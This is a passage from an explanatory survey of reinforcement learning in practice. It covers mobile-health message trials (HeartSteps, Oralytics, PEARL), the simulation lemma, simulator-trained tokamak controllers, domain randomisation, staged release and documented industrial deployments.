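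Suppose the current estimate is that a suggestion after lunch adds 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 100 because there is little data. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, 69% of draws are above zero, so the app sends the suggestion 69% of the time. New data then give an estimate of 150 steps, with the same standard deviation. Combining the two gives an estimate of 100 steps with a standard deviation of 71, and the chance of sending rises to 92%. If each message also reduces later walking by 50 steps, the app should send it only when a draw exceeds 50, which lowers the chance to 76%.

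Unlike epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling explores most where the evidence is unclear, and less as evidence builds up. In the real apps, the algorithm models the effect of a message as a weighted sum of several inputs, with uncertain weights.

Each Oralytics participant provides only 140 decisions, so the algorithms have little data to learn from. Gazi and colleagues explain that with so little data, a simple model can do better than a more accurate but complex one because its estimates vary less by chance. Pooling everyone's data also reduces this variation, but it shifts the policy towards what suits the average person.

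### Keeping the chance away from 0 and 1

HeartSteps keeps the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%, so the 92% in the example would become 80%. Oralytics has similar limits. One reason for these limits is that people change, and an algorithm that stopped sending messages to someone would never detect that the messages had become useful again.

The limits also make the data more useful after the trial. Unlike doctors treating sepsis, the software chooses at random whether to send a message and records the probability, so hidden differences between people cannot bias the choice. Analysts can then estimate a message's effect by importance weighting, as they did for the sepsis policies. The 10% minimum keeps the weight of a sent message at 10 or less. At a 1% chance the weight would be 100, and a single long walk could distort the result. Long series of decisions remain a problem,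 as in the sepsis records, so the data are much more useful for estimating one message's effect on the next half hour than for evaluating a policy followed for three months.

Because of this, participants get some badly chosen messages. With five decisions a day, a 10% minimum chance of sending a message means that even someone whom messages never help gets about one every two days, or 45 in 90 days. Someone who would benefit from every message misses at least a fifth of them.

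In the HeartSteps pilot, the estimated effect of suggestions on one participant fell below zero, but the chance of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high. Another participant responded well at first but began to lose interest around 10 July, and the algorithm did not start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July. The team began revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

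### Testing the algorithm before enrolment

Changing an algorithm in the middle of a clinical trial makes it hard to say what the trial tested. Researchers therefore have to fix the algorithm's design in advance, including how it will learn, and they compare candidate designs in a simulator called a test bed.

Liao and colleagues built their simulator from the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 inactive adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. The simulator replayed each person's recorded locations, weather and random variation in activity, repeating some days to fill 90. Whenever a candidate algorithm sent a message, the simulator added the effect estimated from the trial. The team ran each candidate 96 times per person and chose the settings that produced the most reward. On data from people left out of this tuning, the new algorithm did better than standard Thompson sampling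 for 29 of the 37. However, the simulator did not model people getting fed up and deleting the app.

The Oralytics team had less data to start with. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), their earlier data covered 32 people over 28 days, none of whom had received any messages. The team could see how people brushed, but had to make assumptions about how they would respond to messages.

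Habits can also change between trials. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that walking peaked around midday in the second and third HeartSteps trials, in Seattle. In the fourth, which began in Southern California during the pandemic, it peaked in the morning and late afternoon. The team's simulator learns general walking patterns from about 1,500 people with activity trackers, then adjusts to data from earlier trials and to what experts expect of the next group. It reproduced the fourth trial's patterns more closely than simpler simulators did, but the team has not yet tested whether it helps in choosing a better algorithm.

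### What the trials found

Xu and colleagues list 59 participants in the second HeartSteps trial, 60 in the third and 79 in the fourth, for six, nine and twelve months respectively. (Other accounts differ. Liao and colleagues describe the second trial as lasting 90 days, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) counts 91 users in its HeartSteps data.)

In the pilot of the second trial, seven of the first eight participants walked more after the suggestions started. The average rise was 125 steps in the half hour after each decision. This is weak evidence for the algorithm, because the baseline was a single week before the participants had the app, and the app also encouraged activity in other ways.

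Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. A software fault made seven people's data unusable. To check whether the algorithm had learned anything real, the team used a method from *Did we personalize?*. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in a given situation, then checked whether the algorithm's estimates from the real trial differed from the simulated ones.

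The algorithm learned that a prompt helps in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning when someone already brushes well, has had several prompts and did open the app. A third apparent pattern, that prompts help poor brushers in the morning, was probably due to chance. Everyone in the trial had the app, so these results don't show how much the app improved brushing overall.

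A randomised trial of Oralytics is meant to answer that question. It aims to enrol 230 participants and is listed as running from January 2026 to September 2027, according to Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Both groups get the electronic toothbrush, and one also gets the personalised coaching. The main outcome is how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

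The largest completed trial is Google's PEARL. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received messages from the same set of 155, chosen by RL for one group, at random for another, and by fixed rules based on a survey for the third. The table shows how many more daily steps the RL group gained than each of the others.

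| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not statistically significant) |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 (not statistically significant) |

A gain of 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial, or roughly two minutes of walking a day. The paper's abstract emphasises this comparison with no messages, but it was not one of the four that Lee and colleagues designated as primary. None of those four, which included RL against random messages and against fixed rules in the second month, was statistically significant. The trial is reasonable evidence that messages chosen by RL are better than none, but it does not show whether the advantage of learning over simpler methods lasts beyond a month.

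### Safeguards and software faults

Ethics boards approved the Oralytics trial and its consent procedures in advance, and participants had to agree to let the toothbrush collect data. Staff checked every day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts, as Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. HeartSteps sends nothing if its sensor data suggest that the person is driving.

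Oralytics also had several fallbacks. Every morning, the software prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow the last schedule it had received. If the software could not prepare a schedule, it had a 50% chance of sending a prompt at each decision. It stored faulty data but did not learn from them.

The trial needed all of these fallbacks. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to help 122 young adults use less cannabis.

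| Trial | Fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The learning software crashed twice, affecting 23 and 24 people | Phones followed their saved schedules until engineers restarted the software the next day |
| Oralytics | The central software did not wait long enough for the schedules | Some people got blank schedules; engineers fixed the fault the next working day |
| MiWaves | The algorithm had an outdated list of participants after staff removed fraudulent ones | One person got the decision meant for another; engineers fixed the fault within a day |
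| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran out of memory | The algorithm crashed; engineers added memory and automatic warnings |

No case was detected in either trial of the algorithm itself assigning an unreasonable number of prompts. Ordinary software faults caused more trouble in these trials than exploration did. Staff discovered the blank schedules when they noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled. Participants were unlikely to report the problem because they had no obvious sign that a prompt was missing.

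### Is the harm negligible?

People who get many unwanted messages can start to ignore the app or delete it, and they then lose any benefit it might have had. The trials so far are somewhat reassuring. In *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025), MiWaves participants were generally happy with the timing and frequency of messages. In PEARL, about 10.6% of people in the three message groups withdrew, compared with 13.5% of those who got no messages. Some people in the no-message group may have left because they were disappointed, so the figures don't prove that messages keep people in a trial, but there is no sign that messages drove many people away.

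Annoyance is harder to measure in people who stop responding without formally withdrawing. PEARL's main analysis covered only 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled. It excluded people who were too active at the start. It also excluded people who recorded too few days of steps in either month, some of whom may have lost interest. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can signal disengagement and should not count as a neutral result. It also points out that the reward is often a short-term substitute for health. For example, taking more steps in the next half hour may not improve heart health years later.

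The benefits are also unequal. An algorithm learns less about people who rarely use the app, and use varies widely. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), which uses earlier data to prepare for a future trial, lists 11 participants, one of whom completed the daily check-in on 13% of days and another on 82%. Some people cannot take part. Oralytics is meant to help disadvantaged patients, but its trial required a smartphone with a data plan, Wi-Fi at home and fluent English. In PEARL, 86% of the people analysed were women, so its results may not apply equally to men.

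### Why this does not work for drugs

The features that make live learning practical for phone messages would be dangerous with drugs. A 10% minimum chance for every action would force an insulin pump to give some doses that were probably wrong, given the data already collected. That would violate equipoise, the condition for randomising treatments in a trial. Falling back on a coin toss when data fail to arrive is harmless for a toothbrushing prompt but could kill someone who depends on insulin. A mix-up like the one in MiWaves could also be fatal if one patient received another's dose.

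The effects of a message fade within days, and an ignored message leaves the person much as they were. A drug, by contrast, can build up in the body or do permanent damage before the algorithm has enough data to correct itself.

Trella and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on monitoring that if an action could have side effects, as a drug can, the patient's current state must restrict which actions the algorithm may choose. Random choices among the remaining doses might then be acceptable, but only if doctors consider each dose suitable for that patient at that moment. The REINFORCE trial, which Lee and colleagues list among earlier studies, used RL for six months to personalise daily text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their prescribed pills, but the algorithm did not choose any doses.

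## When a simulator can stand in for the real environment

An app can learn from badly timed messages to real people, but a controller for an insulin pump, a power grid or a car needs a safer place to make mistakes. The argument for using a simulator has four premises:

1. A controller that learns by trial and error must take many bad actions.
2. In these fields, bad actions on the real system are costly.
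3. In a simulator, they cost almost nothing.
4. A policy that does well in the simulator will also do well in reality.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes simulation as a cheap, fast and safe source of experience, but warns that leaving out small details, such as friction or a sensor delay, can make a trained controller inadequate in a real system. The Darmstadt heating policy, for example, did better than the old rules in simulation but worse on the real network. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how large the simulator's errors are and whether the policy's actions lead to situations where those errors occur.

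### How small errors add up

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value (its expected discounted return) can differ between a simulator and reality. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. In the form given in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the lemma is

|V̂ − V| ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ · e_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

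V̂ is the policy's value in the simulator and V is its value in reality. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, γ is the discount factor, and e_R is the simulator's largest error in any single reward. e_P is its largest error in predicting the next state. For one state and action, this error is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state. If a pump has a 1% chance of failing in the next step and the simulator puts it at 0.5%, the probabilities of failing and not failing are each off by 0.5 percentage points, so the error is 0.01.

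With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, e_P = 0.01 and perfect rewards, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002, or 49.5. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so a policy that scores 90 in the simulator could score as low as 40.5 in the real environment. A reward error of the same size, e_R = 0.01, would add only 1 to the bound.

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because an early error can put the simulator in the wrong state for every later step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual formula overstates this effect. It adds a new error at every step, even after the simulator and reality have already diverged, so the total can exceed 100%. Their replacement, for R_max = 1, is

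|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

The table gives both bounds as a share of the highest possible value, with e_P = 0.01 and perfect rewards.

| γ | Effective horizon | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 decisions | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 decisions | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 decisions | 499.5% | 83.3% |

No smaller bound is possible, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and, in the simulator, runs forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its value is 100. If the real machine has a 0.5% chance of breaking permanently at each step, its value is only 66.9. The simulator predicts the next step almost perfectly, but because it leaves out breakdowns, it overestimates the machine's value by about half.

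The simulator may underestimate the best policy's performance by 33 points and overestimate a bad one's by 33, so the policy chosen in the simulator could be up to 66 points worse than the best, twice the error in either estimate.

These are worst cases, because the lemma assumes that errors are as large as possible everywhere and all push in the same direction. In practice, many cancel out. The lemma also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator predicts 20.0 °C and the room reaches 20.1, the lemma counts this as a complete miss, the same as if the room had reached 50. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that error measures that account for distance are often preferable for continuous quantities such as temperature.

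Engineers measure a simulator's average error on past records because they can't check every state and action of a real plant. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this case. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. A low average error on past records is therefore good evidence of the simulator's accuracy only for policies that resemble past practice.

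### Why training finds a simulator's errors

An RL algorithm searches for the policy with the highest simulated score, but a policy can score high either because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose engineers compare 1,000 policies that would all score 50 in reality, and the simulated scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring policy will get about 66 in simulation, 16 points more than it would in reality.

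RL can make this worse by repeatedly returning to the same error. For example, a heating simulator might have a bug that provides free heat whenever the boiler switches on and off within a minute. An ordinary policy might trigger the bug once a month, hardly affecting the simulator's measured accuracy, but a learned policy would trigger it all day. Dann and colleagues make the same point about a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. The pump-and-dump learner may have done something similar when it profited from a price formula that made manipulation unusually easy.

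One remedy is to train several models and penalise actions on which they disagree, as BCOOLER did when it filtered its cooling settings. But models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer, for example if none of them receives an important reading.

Dann and colleagues propose looking for the errors deliberately. They train the simulator M̂ against an adversary that searches for the policy π whose value it misjudges most:

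min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real environment. They prove that finding the worst policy is itself an RL problem, in which the reward for each step is an estimate of the simulator's error there. The simulator then learns from new data collected where this policy goes. It can ignore details that don't affect any policy's value, such as the static on a television in the background. In the team's experiments, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

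But someone has to collect the new data in the real environment, in the situations where the simulator is least accurate. In a building, that might mean running the pumps at an unusual combination of speeds, and in intensive care it could mean giving a patient a treatment because nobody can predict its effect.

### From simulator to tokamak

The best evidence that a policy can go straight from a simulator to a real machine comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable, so a small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the magnets correct it.

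Losing control of the plasma can damage the machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that sudden vertical movements of the plasma can put severe electromagnetic loads on the structure. Of 251 recent experiments on their tokamak, 95 ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and vertical movement caused 77% of these. Research tokamaks are built to survive some disruptions, but live training would cause far too many. At 10,000 decisions a second, ten million training steps would take 1,000 one-second experiments, even if an untrained policy could keep the plasma stable for a full second.

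Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator and ran them without further tuning on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Ten thousand times a second, a policy read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils.

The simulator combined circuit equations, which describe how these voltages drive currents in the coils, vessel and plasma, with the balance of forces inside the plasma:

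∇p = J × B

The left side is the outward push from differences in the pressure p. The right side is the magnetic force on the current density J in the magnetic field B. Only a few properties of the plasma remained uncertain, chiefly its electrical resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. At the start of each simulated run, the team drew new values for these properties from ranges found in earlier experiments. The policy did not receive the values, so it had to learn to work with any of them. The simulator also included sensor noise, delays and small voltage errors in the power supplies.

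Engineers knew the simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so they ended a run with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered those conditions. The policy learned to avoid them and could not exploit the simulator's errors. The engineers used a similar penalty to steer the policy away from coil currents near zero, where the real power supplies sometimes got stuck. This technique only works for faults the engineers already know about.

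Training took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. In each experiment on TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma before the learned policy took over. In the basic test, the policy's typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape, well within the team's targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Past records would have been little use for this, because they contain little or no data on new shapes. However, some measurements settled slightly off target.

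### Later work on fusion

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) did the same on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The policies reached their targets from the first experiment without tuning, and each took less than a day to train.

Xing and colleagues used data from past experiments to build their simulator of EXL-50U, which belongs to a Chinese company. Their policy then controlled the plasma's vertical position in more than ten experiments. In seven representative ones, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing PID controller's, but it needed less control effort from the coils. This is a modest improvement over a good controller, and the comparison makes the result more informative than a demonstration alone.

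Results transferred less well from a model learned from data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controls how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. The policy followed its targets on the real machine, but with persistent errors, and noticeably less well than in simulation. The learned model did not include the equipment's delays, and its measurements were smoother than the real ones.

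The newest work extends the approach to a machine the size of ITER, the large international tokamak, but only in simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), one policy controlled the plasma's stored energy and a measure of its magnetic field. When the researchers changed how the simulated plasma gained and lost heat, the policy still followed both targets at some operating points without retraining. The paper recommends testing such policies in stages on real machines.

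### Why patients and markets are harder to simulate

The equations of electromagnetism hold even for coil voltages that nobody has tried, which matters because training consists largely of trying such voltages. Physicists can also measure the ranges of the plasma's few unknown properties, and magnetic sensors detect an error within a fraction of a millisecond, soon enough for the policy to correct it.

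No equations of comparable accuracy exist for a patient with sepsis. Insulin dosing is an intermediate case because the UVA/Padova simulator has equations for glucose and insulin, but real people change in ways its virtual patients don't fully capture.

A simulator fitted to last year's trading can become wrong once a policy trained in it is used in the market, because other traders react to the policy and look for ways to profit from it. Plasma may behave unexpectedly, but the physical laws that govern it stay the same whichever policy controls it.

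Even when the physics is known, a simulator has to include the parts that matter for the task. The grid simulator Grid2Op calculates power flows from well-understood equations, but it leaves out the fast voltage changes that caused the Iberian blackout. The TCV simulator also left out some physics, such as how heat moves through the plasma, but it represented the plasma's shape and current well enough for the task.

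When the equations for a simulator are missing, a neural network can try to learn them from data, but Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that learned simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be wildly wrong outside the data they learned from. Jeen contrasts two views of how far they might improve. The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, while the "platonic representation hypothesis" holds that neural networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Even if the second view is right, a better model of hospital records may not show what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive.

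### Varying the simulator's parameters

If engineers do not know the exact value of a parameter, they can train the policy across many values, a method called domain randomisation. The policy then maximises its average performance over a range of simulators:

max over π of the average of V_π(M_ξ), with ξ drawn from a chosen range

where ξ stands for the uncertain parameters and M_ξ for the simulator with those values. Liu and David distinguish between varying the physics and varying what a camera would see. OpenAI trained a robotic hand by varying the size, mass and friction of simulated objects, and the policy then worked on a real hand.

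A wider range can make the policy more cautious. Suppose a building takes one to three hours to warm up, depending on its insulation. A policy without information about the insulation must start heating three hours early to be safe, which wastes up to two hours of heat in a well-insulated building. A policy with a memory of recent temperatures could infer how good the insulation is. Degrave and colleagues suggest that memory might also remove the remaining errors in their plasma controller, but caution that such a policy could adapt too closely to the simulator.

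It also matters which parameters vary, and how. Subbotin and colleagues trained their first policies on simulated plasmas that started at random temperatures and cooled during each run. In a real experiment with stronger heating than the policy's reference case, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. For the next policies, the team multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor and held them constant throughout each run. These policies kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved its centre. The two groups of policies also used different reference experiments, so the improvement may not be due only to the change in how temperature and density were simulated.

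Engineers can instead train for the worst case in the range, or add a simulated opponent that disturbs the policy as it learns. But neither method can prepare a policy for something the simulator can't represent. For example, a single-lane traffic simulator can't simulate a driver cutting in from another lane, however much engineers vary its parameters.

### Correcting the gap with real data

Measurements from the real system can correct some of a simulator's errors. Grounded action transformation does this for traffic signals by altering the simulated effects of actions, but in tests it closed less than a third of the gap.

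Xing and colleagues used a simpler correction, an integral term, the part of a PID controller that responds to accumulated error. If a policy keeps a room at 19 °C when the target is 20, the accumulated error grows until the correction is large enough to supply the missing heat. An integral term suits a tokamak because the controller can measure the plasma's position continuously. It would not help with a reward such as survival after 90 days, which is known only once per patient, too late to correct the treatment.

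Records from normal operation are of limited use for recalibrating the simulator because, like Google's cooling logs, they contain little information about untried settings. Deliberate experiments can provide that information, but someone must first decide that the experiments are safe.

### Measuring the gap with a video game

Few researchers have access to a tokamak or data centre on which to compare simulation with reality. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a test platform for this comparison, built from two computers and less than $400 of other parts. One computer runs the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The other receives images of the screen from a camera and sends key presses through an electronic keyboard. Mistakes only waste time, so an agent can also train on the physical system.

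The researchers trained three agents for ten million steps each: one in the ordinary simulated game, one that viewed the game through the camera but controlled it directly, and one on the complete physical system. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an average human player.

| Test set-up | Training time | Agent trained in this set-up | Agent trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
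| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera only | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Complete physical system | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The agent trained in simulation fell from almost 12 times the human level to little better than random play, although the rules of the game were identical. The camera alone was enough to cause this drop, because its picture was slightly blurred, darker and distorted. These changes would hardly affect a human player.

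The simulated game also waits for the agent to choose an action, while the physical one keeps running. Each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, about seven frames of the game. The agent trained on the complete system had to learn under these conditions, and after 19 days it was still at half the human level.

The experiment covers one game and one standard algorithm, and we can't use the Breakout score to predict the gap for a building or a junction. The agent also trained on clean images, so varying their brightness and sharpness might have made it much more robust. But the result is a useful warning against checking only whether a simulator has the right physics. Degrave and colleagues also simulated noise and delays, and the same equations might not have been enough without them.

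### Staged release

Since no simulator is perfect, engineers can give a policy control of the real system in stages. They may begin by using past records to estimate how well the policy would perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests this step in a simulated shop with six discount policies whose true values are known. The best policy was to offer no discounts.

Three methods were used to rank the six policies from 500 recorded sequences of sales with random discounts. One trained a model to predict each policy's long-term reward, but its ranking was useless, with a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking. Customers in this shop get used to discounts and buy less readily without them. Random discounts kept them always expecting some reduction, so the records contained almost no examples of the situations in which the best policy spent 75% of its time. The correlation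 rose to 0.70 with records from seven different past policies, each followed for a whole sequence. These records showed what happens when a shop follows one policy for a long time, which varying individual discounts had not shown.

The next stage is often shadow running, in which the policy makes recommendations but nobody acts on them, as in the AI Clinician's first hospital test. This can reveal software faults and absurd recommendations, but not what would happen if the policy were followed, because the existing controller or staff still make the decisions.

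A small live test is the first chance to observe those consequences. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues ran their policy near the end of experiments, after other scientists had finished with them. It first controlled the plasma for half a second, while the standard fast controller helped hold the vertical position. In the next experiment it had control for longer, and the team switched off the fast controller after three seconds with no change in the quality of control.

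Small tests can miss rare failures like those of the simulated insulin policies. If a system runs for n days without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per day. After 1,000 days without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about one failure every 333 days. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days without one.

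After a failure, switching back to the old controller helps only if it can still return the system to a safe state. It can't remove insulin already under the skin or cancel a completed trade.

### Where RL has reached real use

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives criteria for checking which systems have got through these stages. It counts a deployment as confirmed only if there is documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what limits and fallbacks it had, and how its makers measured its effects. The cases it accepts include YouTube's video recommendations, Facebook notifications, online advertising, ride-hailing, warehouse stock, video compression and BCOOLER.

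Each of the successful systems makes a narrow decision inside a larger system that already works, and usually makes it often enough to produce plenty of data. Mistakes are limited and reversible. At YouTube, for example, the learned policy proposes videos, but a separate program decides which ones to show. When engineers loosened a limit on how strongly any one recorded choice could influence training, viewing time fell by about half a percent.

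Several of these policies, including those at YouTube, Facebook and the BCOOLER sites, learned mainly from records of live operation. Video compression is different because the environment is itself a program, so a policy can train on the same software it will later control. This removes much of the usual gap between a simulator and the real environment. In tests on stored videos, the policy needed 6.3% less data for the same quality, and on part of YouTube's live traffic it saved an average of 4%. According to the survey, these figures should not be treated as the same measurement.

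Gains in live comparisons were mostly between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, whereas the gains reported from simulations and backtests ranged from tens of percent to over 100%. Part of the difference is that live tests compare reinforcement learning with existing systems that engineers have improved for years.

The survey lists no live system in finance or healthcare. Besides the cost and danger of live experiments, it cites the difficulty of randomising decisions and the lack of fast, plentiful feedback as obstacles.

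This explanation is incomplete for share trading, where exchanges produce plentiful data quickly and a broker could randomise its orders. The announcements by JPMorgan and RBC fail the survey's test because they don't include a controlled comparison that outsiders can check. The systems may still save money, and a bank has good commercial reasons to keep the details private.

Healthcare's absence from the list has more to do with the survey's criteria than with the cost of experiments. The Oralytics team documented its algorithm's limits, fallbacks and faults, and PEARL was a large randomised trial. Neither was a permanent service, but the survey includes BCOOLER based on two three-month trials. By the same standard, both health trials belong on the list, even though PEARL's benefit was small. Costly experiments are a much better explanation for the absence of sepsis treatment and insulin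 than for that of phone messages.
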